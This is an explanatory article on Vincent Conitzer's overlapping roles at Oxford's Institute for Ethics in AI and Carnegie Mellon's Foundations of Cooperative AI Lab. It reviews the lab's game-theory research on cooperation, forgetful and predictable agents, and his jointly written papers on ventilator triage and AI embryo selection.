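# Vincent Conitzer's post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and its link to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab

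## The Oxford post and the Carnegie Mellon lab

Vincent Conitzer is a computer scientist who directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. From 2020 to 2025 he was also Head of Technical AI Engagement at the Institute for Ethics in AI, a research institute in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. Many biographies still describe the Oxford post as current, but the institute now lists him among its alumni, with those dates.

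The records of the two jobs show clearly that Conitzer belonged to both the lab and the institute, and for roughly three of those years he held both positions at once. That overlap doesn't by itself make the two organizations partners, and the records contain very little to suggest that they had any formal tie.

### Cooperative AI and the prisoner's dilemma

The lab studies cooperative AI, or how AI systems can reach outcomes that are good for all parties when they interact with each other and with people. Its main tool is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of the problem.

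Suppose two companies each run an AI system that sends data over a shared link. Each system can either hold back or flood the link. Each entry in the table gives the benefit to the first system's company, then the benefit to the second's.

| | Second system holds back | Second system floods |
|---|---|---|
| **First system holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First system floods** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second system holds back, the first company gets 4 from flooding and 3 from holding back. If the second system floods, the first company gets 1 from flooding and 0 from holding back. Flooding is better by 1 either way, so a system built only to maximise its own company's benefit will flood. The same reasoning applies to the second system, so each company gets 1, although each would get 3 if both systems held back. This happens without either system malfunctioning or misjudging the other.

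Game theorists call the result an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. A company whose system stopped flooding while the other carried on would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either company could move from 3 to 4 by flooding. Only the order of these numbers matters.

One way out is to change the payoffs. If the owner of the link charges 2 for flooding, then flooding against a restrained partner yields 2, compared with 3 for holding back, and flooding against another flooder yields −1, compared with 0 for holding back. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the other system does, as it would be with any charge above 1. But this requires an owner who can see what happened and collect the money, and often there isn't one.

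In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that as AI controls more of the world, interactions between AI systems will become more common and their stakes higher. They expect game theory to supply the tools for analysing these interactions, but note that AI agents differ in some ways from the agents game theorists have traditionally studied, which could help as well as hurt. In a talk of the same title, Conitzer (2023) called the bad outcomes "tragedies of algorithmic interaction", after the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource by each overusing it. He said the lab was particularly interested in how the differences between AI systems and people might help to avoid such tragedies.

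### The lab

Conitzer took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2006, spent more than fifteen years at Duke University, and returned to Carnegie Mellon in 2022. The university announced the move in *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*. His main appointment was in the Computer Science Department, where he would lead the new lab. He also received affiliate or courtesy appointments in machine learning, the business school and the Department of Philosophy, so the lab would have had philosophers nearby even without his Oxford post.

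Two funders gave the lab $3.5 million. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, based in Basel, gave $3 million, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, based in London, gave $500,000, its first major grant. In its *Announcements*, the foundation described the lab's goal as creating a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents, "with a focus on achieving cooperation". In its later list of grants, it dated the award 2021 to 2025 and added that the research should help people avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems. The grant also covered workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme.

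Conitzer's biography from his home university, Carnegie Mellon (*Vincent Conitzer*), records both gifts and lists him as an adviser to the Cooperative AI Foundation. It gives no date for that role, so it doesn't show whether he was advising the foundation when it chose the lab.

The lab's assistant director was Caspar Oesterheld, who co-wrote the paper on foundations discussed above. According to his profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The profile includes no Oxford position.

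### The institute and the Oxford post

The Institute for Ethics in AI came out of a £150 million gift to Oxford from Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone. *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI*, from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, introduced a first team of seven philosophers: John Tasioulas as director, two associate professors, two postdoctoral researchers and two doctoral students. They were to work on problems such as face recognition, voter profiling and weaponised drones. The institute describes its mission as offering "independent and informed perspectives on AI ethics" to shape innovation and public debate.

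Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy welcomed Conitzer, who was not in that first group, in a short, undated notice titled *Newly appointed Head of Technical AI Engagement joins Oxford University's Institute*. It describes him as a researcher in AI, game theory, social choice theory (how to combine many people's preferences into one decision) and mechanism design (how to write rules under which self-interested parties produce a good result). It also mentions his work on automated moral decisions and on how to think about AI "agents". The notice connects the work on agents to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about where or when one is in the world rather than about what the world is like.

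Self-locating belief is also among the lab's research directions in the profile that Conitzer wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The overlap seems to come from Conitzer's own interests rather than joint planning, since he already held the Oxford post while he was still at Duke and the lab was only a plan. He brought these interests to Oxford and later built a lab in Pittsburgh around some of them.

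Conitzer received two other Oxford titles with the job or soon after it, a professorship and a visiting fellowship at Pembroke College. In April 2024 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy still listed him as Professor of Computer Science and Philosophy as well as Head of Technical AI Engagement. (The alumni entry shortens the professorship to Professor of Computer Science.) Pembroke wrote in its fellowship announcement, *Professor Vincent Conitzer elected to Visiting Fellowship*, that he would soon leave Duke for Carnegie Mellon and start a lab there. The college described the lab as the next step in his career and did not suggest that Oxford had a part in it.

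In *Professor Vincent Conitzer*, a profile for his Oxford college, Pembroke, Conitzer wrote that his main appointment was in the United States and that he had "a part-time (summers) appointment" at the institute. Carnegie Mellon's announcement of his move also said he would continue part-time at Oxford. He held a real post with a senior title, but he worked in the United States for most of the year.

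The title Head of Technical AI Engagement suggests a go-between who keeps a group of philosophers in touch with the people who build AI systems and with what those systems can do. Conitzer's profile fits that reading, since he wrote there that steering AI towards good outcomes requires engagement with many other disciplines. But no public document gives the post's duties, its pay, how many weeks a year it took, or whether it came with a budget or staff. The only way to learn what the post involved is to look at what Conitzer did while he held it.

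### When the post ended

The sources give different start and end dates. The alumni entry lists 2020 as his start. An unsigned profile on AcademicJobs, a careers site, lists him at Oxford from 2021 to 2026 but cites nothing. The later start has some support, since Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Ethics in AI*, an entry in a directory of British research centres, dates the institute's launch to 2021. Conitzer quite possibly accepted the job in one year and arrived in the next. His CV from about 2022, which he posted on his Duke website, gives years for every Duke position but none for the Oxford ones.

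The end date matters more because it determines whether the present tense is right. Three biographies stored in mid-2026 still described the post as current. They are the Carnegie Mellon biography, one from the Federalist Society (an American legal association), and *Vincent Conitzer*, a speaker's page from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The FAR.AI page introduces him only by his Oxford title and does not mention Carnegie Mellon.

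The three sources that agree are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The first two biographies describe the Oxford post in identical words, so they are almost certainly copies of one text that Conitzer or his office supplied. The FAR.AI page gives only his name and title. Biographies like these can stay online after they go out of date. Several entries on the Carnegie Mellon page are dated October 10, 2025, and if nobody has revised the page since, the description of the Oxford post may still have been accurate then.

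The institute is in a better position to know because it decides who is on its staff, and someone there had to enter Conitzer as a leaver and add an end year. The Institute for Ethics in AI's current staff list, *Institute team*, also did not include him as of August 2026. The institute was not quick to remove people from that list, which still showed a visiting fellow whose term had been the autumn of 2025.

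Conitzer's departure can safely be dated only to 2025, though the alumni page may narrow it to the last three months of that year. The institute groups its leavers by academic year and lists him under 2025–26, and the Oxford year begins in October. But whoever sorted the list may not have applied the dates strictly.

The institute gives no reason for Conitzer's departure, and he does not appear to have commented on it publicly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant to the lab also ran to 2025, but nothing connects the end of the grant to his departure.

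### The institute since then

Nobody on the August 2026 staff list has the title Head of Technical AI Engagement. The nearest equivalent is Head of Human Centred AI, held by Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who helped found the academic study of the Web. Philipp Koralus, a philosopher, directs the institute's Human-Centered AI Lab, which builds open-source software meant to put philosophical concepts such as agency into practice. The institute also has several doctoral students in computer science. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, is a senior fellow from outside the institute through its Accelerator Fellowship Programme for established figures.

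So the institute kept working on technical AI after Conitzer left, but it seems to have lost his area of it. None of the research descriptions on the staff list mentions game theory or cooperative AI. The closest is the work of David Storrs-Fox, a philosopher who studies the ethics of groups made up of humans and AI agents.

The institute also has a new director. Edward Harcourt, a philosopher who works on ethics and the mind, succeeded Tasioulas, at first for a twelve-month term announced in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director of the Institute*. His institute profile, *Professor Edward Harcourt*, still had "Interim" after his title in April 2026. By August the staff list had dropped the word, and Oxford University's feature on him, also titled *Professor Edward Harcourt*, did not include it.

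### Looking for a formal tie

General web searches found no agreement between the universities, no grant that named both the lab and the institute, and no employee other than Conitzer who worked for both. An official partnership would likely have left at least one of these traces. But the searches did not look specifically for contracts, and an exchange of letters between two administrators would probably never appear online, so finding nothing is only modest evidence that there was no official partnership.

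The funding records are stronger evidence, because the Cooperative AI Foundation names Carnegie Mellon as the only institution for its grant to the lab. The foundation announced that grant together with one for work at Oxford in the same period. The Oxford grant, £166,370 for 2021 to 2023, went to Jakob Foerster's multi-agent machine learning group, which is not part of the institute. As far as its list of grants shows, the foundation gave nothing to the institute where Conitzer worked.

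Mapping the Arts and Humanities, the directory of British research centres, also lists the institute's partners. They include three other Oxford centres, the Aspen Institute, the Cosmos Institute and a university in Abu Dhabi, but not Carnegie Mellon or the lab. However, the entry was last updated in September 2026, after Conitzer had left, so an arrangement that ended with his departure might no longer appear.

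## Events in Oxford and papers with Oxford ethicists

The clearest piece of joint work between Conitzer and the institute is the fifth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, held at Keble College, Oxford, and online from 1 to 3 August 2022. (AAAI and ACM are learned societies for AI and for computing.) AAAI's *AIES 2022 Program* (2022) lists Conitzer and John Tasioulas, then the institute's director, as conference chairs. The computer science bibliography dblp lists them first among the six editors of the proceedings in its entry *AIES 2022* (2022). That entry dates the meeting to May 2021, which must be a slip, because the notice for attendees, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI, Ethics, and Society Conference (AIES)* (2022), gives August 2022.

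The programme lists 52 short talks on papers over the first two days, but gives no totals for papers submitted or accepted. None of the talks' titles mentions game theory or cooperation between AI systems. The closest is a talk on how to assign responsibility when several agents act together. Most of the others are about fairness, explanation and regulation, which were the institute's subjects rather than the lab's. The programme also lists Conitzer under Duke, which he was about to leave for Carnegie Mellon. The conference is therefore good evidence that he worked with the institute's director, but it provides none about the lab.

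By the following spring he was running the lab. On 18 May 2023 he hosted and chaired an online colloquium for the institute, "AI Systems, Impacts, and Accountability". The speaker was Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI. According to the abstract in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she argued that language models such as GPT-4 could cut costs in healthcare and law, but that nobody should expect these benefits by default. She also argued that more advanced systems would enable severe harms without proper governance, and called for audits, outside scrutiny and regulation.

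Two of the three commentators held posts at the institute: Elizabeth Renieris, a privacy lawyer also affiliated with Harvard, and Carina Prunkl, a philosopher. The third, Michael Cheng, was a doctoral student in AI engineering at Oxford's Magdalen College. One would expect a Head of Technical AI Engagement to arrange events like this, where an AI company's researcher answers questions from ethicists. The lab is mentioned only in the chair's biography.

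Oxford Talks, the university's events calendar, lists no other event under Conitzer's name, and a list of AI ethics events from Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy covering 2020 to 2025 includes no talk by him. Most of these seminars took place in term and his appointment was for summers, so the lack of listings doesn't prove he was inactive.

One seminar on the faculty's list was in the lab's field. In February 2024 Jakob Foerster spoke on "opponent-shaping", in which a learning agent tries to influence what other agents learn. Foerster's Oxford group had a grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation, so the institute could learn about cooperative AI from researchers in Oxford without the Pittsburgh lab's help.

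### The ventilator survey

Conitzer also wrote several papers with Oxford medical ethicists. One dates from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators. In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) asked the British public which facts about a patient should decide who gets a ventilator.

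They ran two surveys. In June 2020, 525 people typed in up to five features that it would be wrong for a doctor to ignore, and up to five that it would be wrong to consider. The most common features to consider were age (81%), general health (73%) and prospect of recovery (72%). The most common to leave out were race (56%), gender (45%) and economic status (41%). The figure for age is probably too high, because the instructions had used age as their example.

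In November and December 2020 a new sample of 505 people rated thirty features drawn from those answers. The scale ran from +3 (counts strongly in favour of the patient getting the ventilator) to −3 (counts strongly against), with 0 for a feature that should not count. These are some of the averages:

| The patient... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| will die very soon without a ventilator | +2.02 |
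| is pregnant | +1.98 |
| has waited a long time | +1.66 |
| is a health worker infected by COVID-19 patients | +1.44 |
| is likely to live long after treatment | +1.30 |
| has several dependents | +1.06 |
| is physically fit | +0.63 |
| is older | +0.47 |
| is frail | +0.41 |
| has a lower chance of surviving even with a ventilator | −0.21 |
| caught the virus through needless risks | −0.41 |
| once committed a violent crime | −0.65 |

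Chan and colleagues compared these views with the British Medical Association's guidance, which aims at "the greatest medical benefit to the greatest number of people". The public broadly agreed with the guidance about medical need and about ignoring race and gender, but went further on some points. 57% of respondents counted having dependents in a patient's favour, and 46% counted a violent past against a patient. Respondents were divided on a low chance of survival, which matters a great deal if the aim is medical benefit. 51% held it against the patient, while 28% thought it should help. Because they were testing thirty features, Chan and colleagues set a strict threshold for significance, and the average response on low survival did not meet it.

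On average, respondents counted both fitness and frailty in a patient's favour. Twenty-five of the thirty features had positive average ratings, though some only barely. Sympathy may explain part of this, but people may also mildly approve of whatever they are shown when no one loses by it. Respondents rated one feature at a time and never had to choose between two patients. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people who were neutral about disability, or favourable to frailty, might decide differently if forced to choose. They also decline to infer what is right from what is popular, and suggest only that publicly funded hospitals might have reason to take the public's values into account.

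### From survey answers to a moral model

The ventilator survey matches only the first three of eight steps in a method that Conitzer has promoted for building moral judgement into AI. He listed the steps in *Moral AI*, a set of slides about a book of the same name. Researchers ask lay people which features matter, refine the list and confirm it. They then construct cases in which the features conflict, ask which act would be wrong, correct the answers for bias, ignorance and inconsistency, fit a model to each person, and combine the models into one for the group.

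A later study by Conitzer and colleagues gives reason to worry about the remaining steps. In twenty interviews about who should receive a kidney, people used varied rules, changed their minds and lacked confidence in their answers. A simple model of moral judgement gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights. That isn't how someone decides if they always put children first and look at waiting time only to break ties, and no single set of weights fits someone who changes their mind halfway through. A model that always returns an answer also hides the uncertainty of the person it imitates.

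Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. But they give some reason to be cautious about the ventilator averages, since a +1 may record either a settled conviction or a passing thought. The evidence for which features people care about is stronger than the evidence for the numbers attached to them.

The book *Moral AI* appeared in 2024, while Conitzer held both posts, and his slides carry the names of both the lab and the institute. But he wrote it with two Duke colleagues, Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who also co-wrote the ventilator survey. His CV lists a prize that the three shared with two others in 2017, three years before the Oxford post, for a paper on moral decision-making in AI. The slides include "AI-AI interactions", the lab's own subject, as just one of ten present-day safety concerns.

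### Choosing embryos

The other medical project concerned in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Clinicians fertilise eggs in a laboratory, grow the embryos for several days, transfer one to the womb and freeze any others that look viable. An embryologist usually looks at the embryos and picks which one to transfer. Only about 26% of treatment cycles in the UK lead to a live birth, so clinics want to improve this choice. Researchers have trained machine-learning models on images of embryos to help.

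Afnan, Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization*, objected that many of the models on offer were black boxes, either too complicated for anyone to follow or proprietary. They wanted interpretable models, which designers constrain so that a person can understand the reasoning. Such a model might be a short scoring sheet, or a neural network that shows which past embryos a new one resembles.

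Their best argument is that a model can score well without helping a couple choose among their embryos. Researchers often grade these models by AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Suppose a model has learned to detect nothing in the image except the mother's age, and that, in an invented example, 60 of 100 embryos from younger women implant and 20 of 100 from older women do. If we pick one success and one failure at random, half the time the success comes from a younger woman and the failure from an older one, and the model ranks them correctly. In another 42% of cases both come from the same age group, so the model can only guess and gets half of those right. Its AUC is about 0.71. But a couple's embryos all have the same mother, so the model can only guess among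 them.

An embryologist who could see the reasoning would notice that the predictions depended entirely on age. Afnan and colleagues also cite a related flaw that Kan-Tor, Ben-Meir and Buxboim had pointed out in a study with a published AUC of 0.93. Most of the embryos in that study were so poor that a clinic would have discarded them anyway.

They had ethical worries too. Male and female embryos seem to develop differently in the first days, so a black box might favour one sex without anybody noticing. Doctors would struggle to overrule a recommendation they couldn't examine, and a court would struggle to say who was at fault when one went wrong.

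Some parts of this argument are weaker than others. Afnan and colleagues conceded that embryologists' own criteria predict births poorly, and that patients need to know the risks and benefits rather than how evenly the cells divided. Their case also depends on interpretable models being about as accurate as black boxes. They relied on results from other fields for this, since as far as they knew nobody had fully applied modern interpretable methods to IVF. They wrote that clinics might need some other solution if a real gap in accuracy turned up.

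They also asked developers to publish their code and data, so that outsiders could reproduce results and use a good public model as a baseline. In *Data solidarity for machine learning for embryo selection*, Afnan, Afnan and colleagues (2022) extended this to a call for an open repository of embryo data. "Data solidarity", a term they took from a commission of the *Lancet* and the *Financial Times*, means sharing health data for the public good while protecting the rights of the people it comes from. The 2021 paper had already called for anonymised data and informed consent.

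### Trials since 2021

The firmest demand in the 2021 paper was for randomised trials, and nobody had yet published one. Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues (2024) have since reported one, in *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF*, with 1,066 patients at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. They hoped to show that the pregnancy rate with iDAScore, a deep-learning system, was at most 5 percentage points lower than when embryologists chose the embryos. The rate was 46.5% with the system and 48.2% without it. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be anything from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better, so the trial showed neither that the system met this limit nor that it was worse. The live birth rate was 39.8% with the system and 43.5% without it, which was also inconclusive.

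The system took 21 seconds per evaluation, against 208. It did worse with patients who had all their embryos frozen first (49.5% against 61.3%), though Illingworth and colleagues say this could be chance. Clinical Trials Finder lists a further trial of iDAScore in this group. As for the worry about sex selection, the ratio of boys to girls did not differ significantly between the two arms.

A different product did better. In *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, Chang (2026) describes LOTUS, a trial of 442 patients at seven American clinics in which AI selection met its target of being no worse than the usual method. Chang concludes that each system needs to be judged separately. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* explains that even a very good system can help only to a limited extent. When a patient receives her frozen embryos one at a time,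 a better ranking can bring a pregnancy sooner, but she would eventually have received every viable embryo anyway.

Clinics are adopting AI before the evidence is settled. Chang reports that the share of IVF professionals using some form of it rose from about 25% in 2022 to 53% in 2025. So Afnan and colleagues were right that trials were necessary, but their central claim remains open because neither of these two trials compared an interpretable model with a black box. *A brief history of artificial intelligence embryo selection* does report that black boxes did worse than more interpretable models, but Yanhe Liu co-wrote both it and the 2021 paper, so its support is not fully independent.

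### The Oxford co-authors

Four Oxford ethicists worked with Conitzer on these papers: Julian Savulescu, Dominic Wilkinson, Hazem Zohny and Abhishek Mishra. None of them appears to have belonged to the institute. On the 2021 embryo paper, Savulescu and Mishra gave their affiliation as the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a separate centre in the same Faculty of Philosophy. The ventilator paper lists the institute along with Oxford's departments of computer science and philosophy. Conitzer's professorship is in those two subjects, so these affiliations are almost certainly his.

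The ventilator work probably didn't depend on Conitzer's Oxford post. *Which factors should be included in triage?* (Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of the British public on much the same question. Savulescu and Duke's Sinnott-Armstrong were co-authors, but Conitzer was not. That survey ran from 29 May to 22 June 2020, and the first of the two surveys Conitzer worked on began on 10 June. Duke and the Uehiro Centre were already collaborating, and Sinnott-Armstrong was probably the link between them.

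It is less clear how the embryo papers came about. Sinnott-Armstrong did not work on them, and their authors were based at Duke and Oxford and in London, Australia and China. Conitzer's job in the same faculty as Savulescu and Mishra may well have helped bring the group together, but no public source shows who introduced whom. None of these medical papers can be credited to the lab, because the last came out in July 2022, before Conitzer started at Carnegie Mellon.

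## Game theory for agents that forget or can be predicted

The lab itself works on mathematical theory. The research agenda that Conitzer and Oesterheld published in 2023 opens with an example in which two AI systems have goals that almost exactly match people's, yet still produce the worst possible result. Each system supplies one part of a service and picks that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and people care only about the quality of the service. Each system's payoff also depends on that quality, but includes a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts tie.

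If both choose 7, each gets 9, but a system that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other then does best by dropping to 5, and each gains by undercutting the other until both reach 0, the only equilibrium, where each gets 2. With a longer scale, quality still collapses even if the bonus is tiny by comparison. So it isn't enough to give each system good goals separately.

Game theorists usually explain cooperation by repetition, since people behave well when they expect to meet again. But some interactions happen only once. Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe experiments on a social network that flipped from everybody cooperating to nobody cooperating as conditions gradually changed. Their more unusual proposals start from differences between software and people. Someone can copy an AI agent, read its code, simulate it or wipe its memory. Philosophers had studied several such cases for decades,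 mostly as puzzles.

### Copies and readable code

Suppose the two systems in the prisoner's dilemma run the same program, and each must either hold back or flood the link. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Neither system's choice causes the other's, so each should flood the link. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Each system should then hold back, because its copy will almost certainly hold back too.

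Systems that can read each other's code have another way to cooperate. An owner could submit a program that holds back if the other program is identical and floods otherwise. Two owners who both submit it are in equilibrium, but even a trivial difference between their programs makes both programs flood. Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. With probability 1% it holds back, and otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what that program does. When two of these meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but every level has a 1% chance of stopping. The chain therefore ends in a decision to hold back, which every level above copies. With the payoffs from the earlier table, an owner who switched to a program that always floods would get 1.03 on average instead of 3.

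This tells owners which program to submit but, as Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge, it doesn't explain how an agent could work out for itself that it should cooperate. Standard learning algorithms tend to end up in mutual defection.

An agent that can be simulated also may not know whether it is the real one. Suppose one agent can send $10 to a second, which receives triple that amount and can return any part of it. The second agent has no selfish reason to return anything, so the first has no reason to send the money. But if the first agent can simulate the second before deciding, the second has to consider that it may be the simulation. If it is, returning $15 would persuade the first agent to send real money. How much the second agent should return therefore depends on how likely it thinks it is to be the simulation, which is a question of self-locating belief.

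### Sleeping Beauty

The standard puzzle about self-locating belief is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga brought to wide attention in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

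Conitzer and Oesterheld give a version in which a car's AI takes over whenever the human driver makes a serious mistake and, for privacy, keeps no record of having done so. Half of all drivers are good and will make one such mistake, and the other half are bad and will make two. If the AI has just taken over, how likely is it that the driver is good?

Thirders answer 1/3, because among 100 cars there will be 50 wakings with good drivers and 100 with bad ones, so only a third of wakings involve a good driver. Halfers answer 1/2, because the AI was certain to wake at least once whoever the driver was, so waking gives it no new information about the driver.

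One way to try to settle the matter is to ask which answer leads to better decisions. Suppose that at every waking Beauty can take a bet that pays her if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. The table shows the gain she would expect from accepting, first before the experiment, when she knows she'll bet once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and then on waking.

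| | Bet pays $1 on tails | Bet pays $2 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the experiment** | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| **Thirder, causal** | −$0.33 | +$0.33 |
| **Halfer, evidential** | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| **Thirder, evidential** | +$0.33 | +$1.67 |
| **Halfer, causal** | −$1.00 | −$0.50 |

She should refuse the first bet and accept the second. A thirder who follows causal decision theory gets both right, and so does a halfer who follows evidential decision theory. The evidential thirder accepts the bad bet because she counts the second waking twice, once in her probability and once in assuming that she'll bet the same way both times. The causal halfer never counts it, so she refuses the good bet. Betting can therefore rule out some combinations of belief and decision theory, but it doesn't settle whether the right probability is 1/3 or 1/2.

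Conitzer and Oesterheld credit the pairing mainly to philosophers writing between 2004 and 2010. They add that it holds only to a first approximation, since each decision theory has several variants. Conitzer had published on the problem by 2015, five years before his Oxford post, describing a set of bets on which some evidential decision theorists lose money.

### The absent-minded driver

A second puzzle about forgetting comes from economics. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced a driver whose road has two junctions that look the same to him. At either one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. The payoff is 0 for exiting at the first junction, 4 for exiting at the second, and 1 for driving past both.

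If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. Suppose he continues with probability p at each junction. He exits at the second with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The expected payoff there is 4/3, the best he can achieve.

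The problem arises when he reaches a junction and reconsiders his plan. With p = 2/3, he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so it seems reasonable to assign probability 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. Suppose he now picks a new p to follow from here on. His expected payoff would be 4p − 3p² if he is at the first junction and 4(1 − p) + p if he is at the second. The weighted average is highest at p = 1/3. He has learned only what he expected to learn, yet he wants to abandon his plan. If he always switched to p = 1/3, his average payoff would fall from 4/3 to 1.

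Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is none once one separates the planning stage from the decision at the junction. On the road he controls only the junction he is at, and should take his behaviour at the other one as given. This is how a causal decision theorist reasons, and here is the calculation with p = 2/3 at the other junction:

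- Exiting now pays 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second. The average is 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing now pays 1 at the second junction. At the first it takes him to the second, where he exits with probability 1/3 and continues with probability 2/3, for an average of 2. Altogether that is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to change his plan. No other value of p makes them equal. If he planned to continue with a probability below 2/3, continuing now would look better, and if he planned to continue with a higher probability, exiting would.

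An evidential decision theorist with halfer beliefs reaches the same answer more directly. Every trip passes at least one junction, so he learns nothing about which trip he is on from being at one. Whatever he chooses now he will also choose at the other junction. He therefore maximises 4p − 3p², as before.

### How hard the best plan is to find

Most games with forgetful players are much harder to solve than the driver's. His expected payoff is a polynomial in p. Expected payoffs in other games of this kind are also polynomials, because they are calculated by multiplying the probabilities along each route by the payoff at its end and adding up the results. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that any polynomial can also be turned into such a game, so finding the best plan is as hard as finding the highest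 point of an arbitrary polynomial. The paper proves that this is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method would also provide fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known ones.

One of their proofs shows how forgetting creates the difficulty. It starts from a classic hard problem, which is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. In the game, chance picks one condition and a player sets its three variables one at a time. The player sees which variable to set, but doesn't know which condition chance picked and forgets its earlier answers. It gets a payoff of 1 if the condition holds and can be sure of this only if one set of answers works for every condition, whereas a player who knew the condition could always satisfy it.

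Because the best plan may be too hard to find, Tewolde and colleagues considered two weaker standards and matched each to a feature of the polynomial.

| Standard | What it requires of a plan |
|---|---|
| **Best plan** | No other plan has a higher expected payoff |
| **Evidential, with halfer beliefs** | No change to the choice probabilities in any one situation, however large, raises the payoff |
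| **Causal, with thirder beliefs** | The slope of the payoff offers no gain from a small change |

Every best plan meets the evidential standard, and every plan that meets the evidential standard meets the causal one, but the reverse is not true. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues extended the work to several players in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), and their version of the driver problem has three junctions. The driver gets 6 for exiting at the third and nothing otherwise, so continuing with probability p gives him an expected payoff of 6p²(1 − p). The best plan is again to continue with probability 2/3, which yields about 0.89. But a causal decision theorist who plans always to exit sees no reason to change, even though the plan yields 0, because continuing once would only bring him to the second junction, where he expects to exit for nothing. An evidential decision theorist would notice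 that a general policy of sometimes continuing has a higher expected payoff.

Causal solutions are, however, easier to find than evidential ones. According to the 2023 paper, a computer can find very precise causal solutions through repeated small improvements, though this may take impractically long. A fast method exists for rougher answers. For evidential solutions, there is no fast general method for finding even rough answers unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *Imperfect-Recall Games* adds that a fast method for rough answers does exist when the player has only a few options in each situation.

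With several players, there may be no equilibrium. In one example from the 2024 paper, a footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. The shot works only if the two choices match. No pair of strategies is stable in this game. If she always goes left, the goalkeeper will dive left, so she needs to be unpredictable. But if she picks at random both times, half her shots fail because her choices don't match, and she would do better to settle on one side.

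Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium or an evidential solution is probably harder, in either case, than the NP-complete problems. A causal solution always exists, and finding one is about as hard as finding an equilibrium in an ordinary game where nobody forgets.

Both papers end with the question of whether this favours causal reasoning, at least for agents with limited computing power. The example of the three-junction driver suggests that any advantage is limited, because a solution that is easy to find may be worth nothing. The hardness results also concern the worst cases, and many practical games may be easier. In *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games* (2025), Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan looked for types of games with forgetful players that a computer can solve quickly.

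### Which part of Oxford wrote these papers

Paul Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, co-wrote both papers, so they are joint work between the lab and Oxford. But neither mentions the institute, even in its funding acknowledgments. The title pages of the 2023 and 2024 papers both list Conitzer under the lab and the "University of Oxford", with no department, and give Goldberg the same Oxford affiliation. Goldberg's email address belongs to Oxford's computer science department.

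Goldberg and three co-authors had recently shown that the slope-climbing class Tewolde and colleagues used is exactly the overlap of two older classes. A team that wanted to classify these games would therefore have had a good scientific reason to approach him, whether or not Conitzer had a post in the philosophy faculty. Conitzer's summers in Oxford may have made his involvement easier, but the papers don't show that.

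### Taking money from a causal decision theorist

Conitzer and Oesterheld were working on predictable agents before the lab existed, and apparently before Conitzer's Oxford appointment too. Abram Demski's online post *Dutch-Booking CDT*, which other posts were already linking to in January 2019, mentions Oesterheld's work on similar ideas. The published version of that work, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), lists only Duke as an affiliation. Oxford's research archive has a copy, but its record gives a deposit date of August 2023, more than two years after publication, so the copy is not evidence that the institute had a part in the work.

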